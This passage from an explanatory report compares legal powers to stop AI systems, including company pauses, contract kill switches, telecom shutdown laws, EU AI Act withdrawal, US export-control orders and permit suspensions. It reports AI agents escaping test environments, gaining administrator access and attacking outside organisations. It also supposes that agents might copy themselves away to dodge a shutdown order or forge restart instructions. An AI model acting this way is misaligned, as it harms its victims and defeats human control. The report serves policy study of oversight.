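Both pauses were voluntary, so a leading developer will sometimes stop valuable work without being forced to. OpenAI later said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed shared safety thresholds for all leading developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But each pause followed an incident. The pauses are evidence that the company will react to a visible failure, and much weaker evidence that it would stop on a warning alone, which it failed to do in June.

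Anthropic took a different view in August. Citing a 186-page risk report, it argued that its safeguards were strong enough and that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as those safeguards held. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded to its own models' break-ins by freezing the configuration of some training environments and pausing non-essential training. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. The two companies had similar problems but chose different kinds of pause, and each judged its own evidence.

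OpenAI has since proposed a stricter default. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Staff would then have to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

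Neither pause took a product away from paying customers, and doing that would be a harder test. The pauses also don't show what would happen if the safety staff wanted to stop and the chief executive did not, or if the board wanted to overrule them both. Anthropic did withdraw two released models in June 2026, but because the government ordered it to.

### What a business customer can stop

A business that buys AI as a service can stop its own use of it by disabling its keys, withdrawing an agent's access to company files, or turning off an AI feature if the supplier provides a setting for that. It cannot stop the model on the supplier's servers, where other customers can still use it.

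In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says companies know they do not control a supplier's AI system and can no longer shut it down themselves, because it does not run on their premises. She adds that large companies do not always know when a supplier has turned on an AI function in software they already use. Some companies are therefore asking for contract terms similar to a kill switch, so that they can intervene when a supplier's AI does something they do not want.

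To be useful in an emergency, such a contract would need to state who at the supplier must answer a request, how quickly, and what proof of the stop the customer will get. The buyer also needs an internal rule that says which employee may use the right and how much they may stop, so that a small fault does not shut down a system the whole business depends on. The buyer and supplier negotiate the contract terms, and a small customer may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

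Contracts can also settle who pays for damage. This is especially useful when a customer has retrained a supplier's model on its own data, because it may be hard to prove whether the model, the data or the customer's management of the system caused the harm. Bhargava adds that some states will not accept the defence that the AI itself was responsible. In light of the July break-in, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised companies to keep checking their suppliers carefully and to insist on robust contracts.

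Even a strong contract would have done little about the break-in itself. OpenAI's agents were running in its research systems, so a customer suspending its ChatGPT service would not have affected them. Hugging Face had a commercial relationship with OpenAI, but OpenAI was the customer. The victim of a runaway agent may have bought nothing from the agent's operator, and so may have no contractual right to stop a service.

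## How do telecom laws decide who may cut off a service?

A victim who has no contract with the company behind a dangerous service has to ask a public authority to stop it. Governments have had the power to cut off communications for decades. The United States, India and the United Kingdom have laws that grant this power, but the laws differ on who decides, what counts as an emergency and who checks the decision afterwards. Telecom companies must also report security breaches, under separate rules.

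### The President's power over networks

In the United States, the President has the widest power to cut off communications. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) makes it easier to close radio stations than wire facilities. The President may close any radio station after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, a public disaster, or any "other national emergency". To close a facility for wire communication, the President must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, a few weeks after the country entered the Second World War. The radio power has no fixed time limit, but a wire closure must end within six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress decides.

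In both cases the President judges whether the closure is necessary, and the section requires no prior hearing or court approval. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $5,000. An individual can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to 20 years if the intent was to harm the country or help a foreign one. If the government takes over a facility for its own use, it must pay the owner just compensation, and an owner who thinks the sum is too low can accept 75% of it and sue for more. The section does not provide for compensation if the President only closes the facility.

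JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls these powers sweeping and perhaps troubling. That description is hard to dispute for radio, because mobile phone networks depend on it and any proclaimed national emergency is enough to invoke the powers.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

A presidential proclamation is poorly suited to a local emergency such as a bomb threat in a road tunnel. After the London transport bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four tunnels leading to and from New York City, fearing similar attacks there. They told neither the phone companies nor the public, which caused disorder at a time when people most needed to communicate, according to NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*. NSTAC, an industry-led committee that advises the President on telecommunications, recommended a single process for such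 decisions, and in March 2006 federal officials approved one, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser designates, or an official at the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides to shut down service. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a joint government and industry body within DHS. The centre confirms that the request is genuine, asks a set list of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the phone companies in the area. A similar process restores service. A shutdown can cover one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area.

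NSTAC's description leaves it unclear whether the centre can refuse a request if the answers to its questions are unsatisfactory. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, read it as requiring the centre's permission. In a sworn statement reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2014), DHS official James Holzer called SOP 303 a "unified voluntary process" and said it makes officials consider hazards such as the loss of emergency calls. So SOP 303 is a procedure for coordinating requests and does not by itself give anyone the legal power to compel a phone company to cut off service.

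Bankston (2012), writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected that SOP 303 does not provide for court review before or after a shutdown. It also gives the people who lose service no notice and no chance to challenge the decision.

### The BART shutdown and California's response

A protest in San Francisco made these objections urgent. In July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the regional rail system, shot and killed Charles Hill, who the officer said had attacked him with a knife. A protest that month disrupted several stations without injuring anyone. When organisers planned another for 11 August, BART cut mobile service in four stations for three hours, according to EPIC.

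BART (2011) explained that protesters had planned to coordinate by phone and that crowded platforms could become dangerous. It also said that passengers could still use train intercoms and courtesy telephones, and that staff with radios were present. But BART assessed the danger, decided to cut off phone service and carried out the shutdown itself, with nobody outside the agency to question whether a planned protest justified cutting off everyone on the platform.

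In CDT's *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*, campaigners asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, to declare that local police could not suspend mobile service without an order from a court, the FCC or a state regulator. CommLawBlog's *Can your local police shut down cell phone service* (2012) reported that the FCC had opened an inquiry. BART had meanwhile adopted its own policy, which allowed shutdowns only in "the most extraordinary circumstances" that endangered people or threatened to destroy property or substantially disrupt trains (Zeman, 2011, *BART Adopts Cell Shut-Down Rules, FCC Investigates*). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, wrote that BART's board had in effect admitted that the August shutdown would not have happened under this policy. However, a large protest could easily disrupt trains, and BART itself would still decide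 whether an emergency justified a shutdown.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017), which is in force, generally bars state and local bodies from interrupting phone service to protect public safety or prevent crime without a court order. The judge must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, and that serious and immediate danger will follow without quick action. The interruption must also be narrow enough to protect lawful speech and leave people ample other ways to communicate.

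In an extreme emergency involving immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, an agency may cut off service without a court order if it has no time to get one. It must then apply to a court within six hours if possible, and within 24 hours at the latest. An official who applies after six hours must explain the delay under penalty of perjury. Anyone who loses service can ask a court to restore it. A phone company that relies on an order in good faith has a complete defence against lawsuits.

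If the interruption would affect every customer in an area, the agency must send its order to the governor's emergency office, which decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out. A local official therefore cannot cut off service to a whole area alone, even with a judge's order.

### The fight over a secret procedure

In July 2012 EPIC requested the full text of SOP 303 under the Freedom of Information Act. DHS replied that it could not find the document. After EPIC sued, DHS found the procedure and released a copy with nearly everything blacked out. Holzer explained that anyone who learned the verification methods could impersonate an authorised official and interfere with a shutdown, so the network could still be used to set off bombs.

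A district court ruled for EPIC in November 2013 because DHS had not precisely identified the people whom disclosure would endanger. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in February 2015. The law exempts law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual", and the court held that DHS did not have to identify the individual. EPIC's *Petition of the Electronic Privacy Information Center for Rehearing En Banc* (2015) argued that Congress had meant to protect people such as informants, witnesses and officers' families, and that the ruling would let agencies hide almost any security procedure. The full court declined to rehear the case. DHS released a version with some new information in July 2015, and the Supreme Court refused to take the case in January 2016.

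These rulings decided what the public may read about SOP 303 but left open whether a shutdown under it would be lawful. Holzer's fear of impersonation is a good reason to conceal passwords and contact details, but a weaker reason to conceal the questions used to decide whether a shutdown is necessary. Without those questions, outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed their own test.

### India's written orders and review committees

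India publishes its full procedure in the *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, which took effect in November 2024. Normally only the most senior civil servant in the national home ministry or a state's home department may suspend a service. If getting an order from that official is not feasible, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank may issue it, but it lapses unless the senior official confirms it within 24 hours.

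Before issuing the order, the official must consider whether any other reasonable means would work. The order must state its reasons, define the area and type of service, and last no more than 15 days, and the official must publish it. A police officer of at least superintendent rank sends it to a nodal officer, whom every telecom company must appoint in each service area to receive and carry out such orders.

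A review committee receives a copy of the order within 24 hours, meets within five days and can set the order aside. But all its members are senior officials of the government that issued the order, and none is a judge. The rules also do not stop an official from issuing a new order when the 15 days run out.

Several of these safeguards come from *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a January 2020 Supreme Court judgment. Bhasin, a journalist, had challenged the communications blackout that began in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. According to Human Rights Watch's *India: Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities*, the court called an internet suspension a "drastic measure" that governments may consider only when necessary and unavoidable, after checking for a less intrusive remedy. Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns* reports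 that the court also ruled out indefinite suspensions, required governments to publish their orders so that people could challenge them, and confirmed that courts could review those orders. Jammu and Kashmir still did not regain 4G mobile internet until February 2021, 13 months after the judgment.

In January 2024 the court also pressed for openness about the reviews, telling Jammu and Kashmir that review orders were "not meant to be put in the cupboard", according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panel's orders on J&K internet curbs* (2024). PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* warned that the draft of the 2024 rules did not require committees to publish their findings. The final rules still require committees only to record their findings.

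### Britain's two kinds of direction

In Britain a minister decides and the telecom regulator, Ofcom, gives the instruction. Under section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003*, the minister can require Ofcom to direct a company to suspend or restrict its network or service. The minister must have reasonable grounds for believing that this is necessary for national security, or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. Ofcom must comply, and a company that continues despite the direction commits an offence under the next section of the Act. A court can test whether the minister had reasonable grounds, whereas the American President need only deem a closure necessary.

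Britain used a different power to force equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers order British phone companies to stop using a supplier's products. According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, ministers must publicly designate the supplier as a security risk, send it a copy of the order, and normally let both the supplier and the phone companies respond first. In August 2026, ministers proposed extending a less transparent version of this power to other sectors.

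A vendor direction binds the supplier's customers, so it works even when the supplier is abroad and would ignore a British order. But it takes effect much more slowly than section 132, because engineers have to replace equipment while the network keeps running.

### How governments use these powers

Governments often cut off communications, but rarely because of a threat such as a bomb in a tunnel. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), the latest annual count by the digital rights group and its partners, recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, the most in any year so far. Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026) puts the previous year's total at 304 in 55 countries and reports that conflict was the leading trigger for the third year running.

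Many shutdowns also last longer than any plausible emergency. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports that 75 of the shutdowns counted in 2025 continued into 2026. Access Now listed seven countries, including the United States, as first-time offenders.

Officials usually give a security reason for shutdowns, which may be sincere, but the timing is often political. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links Russian disruptions to alleged drone threats and to major political events. According to Access Now, Tanzania had a five-day blackout during its October 2025 elections, which election observers publicly condemned.

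Estimates of the cost of internet shutdowns vary widely. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*, an online tracker, put lost economic output worldwide at about $83 million over the 12 months to early 2026. Namma KPSC's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026), a summary for Indian exam candidates, gives a loss of about $323 million for India alone in 2024. The estimates differ in both years and coverage. The Internet Society had recorded only 96 shutdowns since January 2025, far fewer than Access Now. Estimates of lost output also exclude much of the harm to individuals, such as when a family's welfare payment does not arrive.

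Most of the evidence on whether officials follow the rules comes from India, where researchers can check whether governments publish their shutdown orders as required. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) found that most of the state governments responsible for 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 still did not publish their orders. Verfassungsblog's *Why don't they just stop stopping the internet?* reports that when campaigners asked states whether they were following the *Bhasin* judgment, Meghalaya replied that it had not known of the judgment. The Supreme Court later dismissed a petition asking it to enforce its own guidelines.

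SFLC.in's *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act* found that states' practices still depart from the 2024 rules. A Digital Defenders Network review, summarised in Vajiram & Ravi's *Internet Shutdowns in India*, found that an official in Uttar Pradesh suspended the internet in Bareilly district in October 2025 under an 1885 law and the 2017 rules, both of which had already been replaced. InternetShutdowns.in describes shutdowns in Assam with no end date, which both the court and the 2024 rules forbid.

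Other signs are more encouraging. SFLC.in notes that when Odisha suspended services in December 2025, its notification at least cited the current law. Access Now counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, the fewest since 2017, although the count does not show that the new rules caused the fall.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A telecom shutdown works because the government knows which company runs the network, can reach its equipment and can punish it for refusing. These conditions also hold for a large developer serving a model from its own country, but not for an agent that has copied itself to servers rented under someone else's name. India's nodal officers and SOP 303's list of phone companies would not help with such an agent, because investigators would not yet know which company to call. Section 706 covers only stations and facilities within US jurisdiction, and a model serving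 American users may run elsewhere.

Shutting down equipment in one place also affects AI users differently from phone users. Turning off the phone masts in a tunnel affects people in the tunnel, but turning off a model in one data centre may cut off customers on several continents and leave the same model running in another building. If an AI order had to define the area and service it covers, as India requires for telecom orders, it would need to name the model version, the capability and the users. Even then, the order would not work if the company could not tell its users apart, as Anthropic could not in June 2026.

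Unlike a phone network, an AI agent with internet access might read a published shutdown order and copy itself elsewhere before anyone carried it out. That is a reason to delay publication, but it does not justify the kind of permanent secrecy that DHS won for much of SOP 303. California's law offers a sensible compromise. An agency may hold back public notice if the emergency requires it, but must still go to court within 24 hours.

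Checking that an order is genuine matters at least as much for AI as for phones. An agent with administrator access, which OpenAI's agents gained in July 2026, might forge an instruction to restart a model. A central body that confirms each request, as in SOP 303, would help if it used a channel the agent could not reach. Companies would also need a named contact who could receive the order at any hour.

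For a foreign model, the Huawei precedent is more useful than a shutdown order. A government that cannot make a foreign developer switch off its servers can still order domestic companies to stop using the model. That would reduce dependence on a risky supplier, but it would not stop an agent from attacking from abroad.

The safeguards in telecom law apply best to cases like the order against Anthropic, where the government knew which company to order and the company obeyed. India's rules would have required the government to publish its reasons, whereas the letter it sent gave no specifics. California's would have required it to apply to a court within a day. The order lasted 18 days, three days longer than India allows for a single order.

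India's record suggests that such rules are not enough on their own, since the internet still goes off when officials cite a repealed law or fail to publish an order. The 24-hour confirmation rule is more reliable because the order lapses if the senior official does nothing, and the company can then restore the service without first winning a court case.

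## What powers do governments already have to stop an AI system?

Telecom laws affect AI only through the networks that carry it. The EU's AI Act lets an authority act against a model directly, including by taking it off the market. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent law. When its government wanted two models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export control rules.

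### Taking a model off the EU market

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the companies that provide such models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The AI Office will usually want to evaluate a model before acting against it. Article 92 allows this if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, perhaps after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

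*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows this access to include the weights, the machines that host the model and anything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the company turn off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. With this access, evaluators could probably confirm that one model among many had stopped, which is hard to tell from outside a data centre.

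Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 sets fewer conditions for requesting a withdrawal than for requesting steps to reduce a systemic risk, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme measure. Before requesting steps to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. For a withdrawal, it need only judge the step necessary and appropriate, but EU courts would still expect it to be proportionate.

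Article 93 sets no deadlines, so the Commission decides how quickly to act. The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider instead of going further. If the Commission is considering a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. An evaluation, a dialogue and a request could easily take months.

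The July regulation lets the Commission act more quickly in urgent cases by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no waiting period, so an order could in principle follow within days of an incident. It also sets no end date for an order, whereas a telecom suspension order in India lasts 15 days at most.

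A provider would have grounds to challenge such an order. Neither Article 92 nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. The Commission introduced them in a regulation meant to settle the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a court might decide that closing the market to a product goes beyond such arrangements. The regulation also has an awkward phrase, that the Commission may order interim measures "before opening proceedings", which, read literally, means it loses this power once a formal case begins.

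A withdrawal would also affect only the EU market, so the developer could still serve customers elsewhere and use the model internally. Withdrawal would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the more active of the two models involved.

### National authorities and the stop button

Article 79 gives powers to national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also deals with unsafe toys and appliances. It covers AI systems, which are finished products, but not the models inside them. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

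If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system from its national market or withdraw it, without waiting for other member states or the Commission to respond. They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

This procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but its use is limited for now. An order requires a breach, and the EU has postponed many of the rules that a dangerous system would be likely to break. Technical standards and national preparations were running late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main duties for high-risk systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or border control, were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems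 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, national authorities can act mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the Act's transparency rules.

The delay also covers the Act's stop-button requirement. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". An abrupt stop can be dangerous, so software that helps run a water supply, for example, may need to hand over to manual controls first. But Article 14 gives this control to the organisation using the system and doesn't authorise any official to use it. It also doesn't apply to a general-purpose model as such, or to an agent in a developer's laboratory.

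Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has replaced national authorities as the sole body responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. ChatGPT is one such system, because OpenAI builds it on its own models. If a national authority asks the office to act against such a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

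In return, the AI Office gained the powers of a market surveillance authority. These include measures from a 2019 EU regulation on product checks, such as rendering a product inoperable. That is about as close as EU law comes to a kill switch, although the company would still have to carry out the order for a hosted service.

### Models that are still in testing

The July break-in happened during a test, which makes it harder to tell whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before a company puts it on the market or into service. It separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company using either exemption could argue that the AI Office has no authority over what happens inside its laboratory.

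The Commission is now testing that argument. In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed.

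People familiar with the inquiries countered that even if the tests were research, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A duty that covers development would make little sense if it ignored everything that happens before release.

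But Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, and under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, that term does not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's case is therefore stronger for a model that was already on sale when it misbehaved than for one that a company trained, ran internally and never intended to sell. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit fits poorly here because it concerns deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to leave.

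Even academics can lose the exemption if they publish their work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who post their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. A university team that uploads a small model may therefore have more duties for it than a large company has for a far more powerful model that it keeps to itself.

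On 6 December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. It said it had "only sent requests for information", and Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's first use of the new powers has been an investigation after the event, although it had less reason to hurry because OpenAI had stopped the agents itself in July.

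Politics may slow enforcement further. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's digital markets rules.

### The American export-control letter

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without first publishing a new rule. In August 2022 Nvidia received such a letter about its A100 and H100 AI chips, and the licence requirement for China and Russia took effect immediately.

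The June 2026 order seems to have worked the same way. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies the department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the issuer. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog quotes the letter as imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic's two models. On that reading, the government never ordered a worldwide shutdown, and foreigners could have kept using the models under a licence.

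The law is unsettled on whether this was allowed. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so it is unclear what the developer has exported. One theory is that access to the model gives away its technology, because customers could use its answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with selling a compiled program. A skilled engineer might work out the program's technology with enough work, but the rules do not treat the sale as a release of that technology. It is hard to see why they should treat the possibility of distillation differently.

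Rozenshtein has suggested another basis: a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a restricted item. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named whole models and did not say which restricted items their answers could help to build. This theory would better suit a narrower order covering only certain kinds of answer.

A company that challenges an export control decision in court usually cannot rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from that statute. The company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to make.

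The power can take effect quickly, since Anthropic disabled both models within hours. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's article, concludes that the government has a working kill switch but no doctrine for when to use it, and no independent technical standard or process for settling disputed facts. It adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should have such a power, with protection against arbitrary use.

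The missing criteria matter because the stated ground could apply to almost any model. R Street, a think tank, pointed out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching and asked whether each new one would justify a shutdown. An order can also harm the people it is meant to protect. CEPA, another think tank, said the June shutdown hurt defenders who were using the models to secure their systems. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be disproportionate. Nobody outside the government can tell which of these is true without a published standard.

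The order also departed from the administration's policy. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Executive Order 14409, which the President signed on 2 June, created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the government imposed a licence requirement on two models that were already public.

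### Other emergency laws in the United States

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in force since 1977, lets the President block or regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Act therefore applies much more readily to a Chinese model sold in the United States than to an American model that escapes from an American laboratory.

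The Act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on these exemptions to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A chatbot company could make a similar argument, since its product is largely text and images.

The government had more success with Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned its products under rules based on the same emergency powers. The process took far longer than the Anthropic order, but the department published the findings behind the ban and allowed software updates until 29 September to give customers time to switch.

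The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a poorer fit. It lets the President make companies give priority to government contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. He might use the allocation power to direct computing capacity away from a dangerous training run, but that would stretch a law meant to secure supplies. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. The best-known attempt to apply it to a frontier developer was meant to compel supply rather than stop a system. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits on military use.

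### Asking a company to stop

A government can also ask a company to stop without ordering it to. In early December 2026, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, had asked AI companies to pause some of their research on cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

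VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December about the weaknesses they had found, but did not announce a pause in it. The NSA then disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

A request like this needs no statute, and the agency does not have to prove anything or publish its reasons. The company can refuse without breaking the law. It can also agree to part of the request, which may produce a more sensible result than a hurried order. Secrecy also had a purpose here, because announcing where the weaknesses were could have helped attackers. But a court has little to review when there is no order, and the public cannot find out whether anyone complied.

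How voluntary such a request is depends on what happens to companies that refuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its new models. The export-control letter followed. After that, any developer would have reason to treat a government request as a warning.

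The NSA's formal role is modest. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* says the June executive order lets the agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and set up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily. VandeHei describes stricter government control in practice, "like a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He does not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim or learn what standard officials applied.

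### Britain and China

Britain's broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is in force. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the government can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Human welfare includes supplies of money, food, water and energy, and electronic communications. The government could therefore use a regulation to order a British data centre to switch off an AI system that was attacking the electricity grid.

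A senior minister can make such regulations alone if the usual route, through the King and the Privy Council, would cause serious delay. That could take hours. The regulations must be proportionate, and the minister must be satisfied that existing law is too slow or too weak. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. They cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, which may not deter the managers of a large company. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate Act instead.

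China relies more on continuous control of companies than on declared emergencies. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, allows the authorities to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law.

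The Chinese measures have a gap much like the EU's. They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would probably not cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, although other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, might apply.

### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

One American regulator has stopped an AI system by withdrawing a permit. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

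On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath the taxi. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the complete footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems. It also found that they had let the video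 "speak for itself" instead of telling officials about the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its two main grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The decision came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. Most of the delay in the first 11 days therefore came from missing evidence, a problem that quicker legal powers would not have solved.

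The suspension was also partial, since Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. The DMV had no authority over Cruise's cars in Texas or Arizona, but the company paused its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension.

The DMV set no end date. It told Cruise how to apply to get the permits back and said it would approve an application only once it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. Cruise changed its software, replaced much of its leadership and returned to Bay Area roads in 2024 with human drivers, but it never regained the driverless permits. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

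The permit gave the DMV advantages that the Commerce Department lacked in June 2026. Cruise had accepted the conditions before it put a car on the road, published regulations listed the grounds for suspension, and Cruise had to show that it was safe to resume. American AI developers normally need no permit to train or release a model, so officials who want to stop a model have no permit to suspend.

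## How would the shutdown laws proposed in 2026 work?

Proposals in Congress, California and the British Parliament would give officials powers designed to stop AI systems, so they would not have to rely on export law or vehicle permits. None of the proposals is in force.

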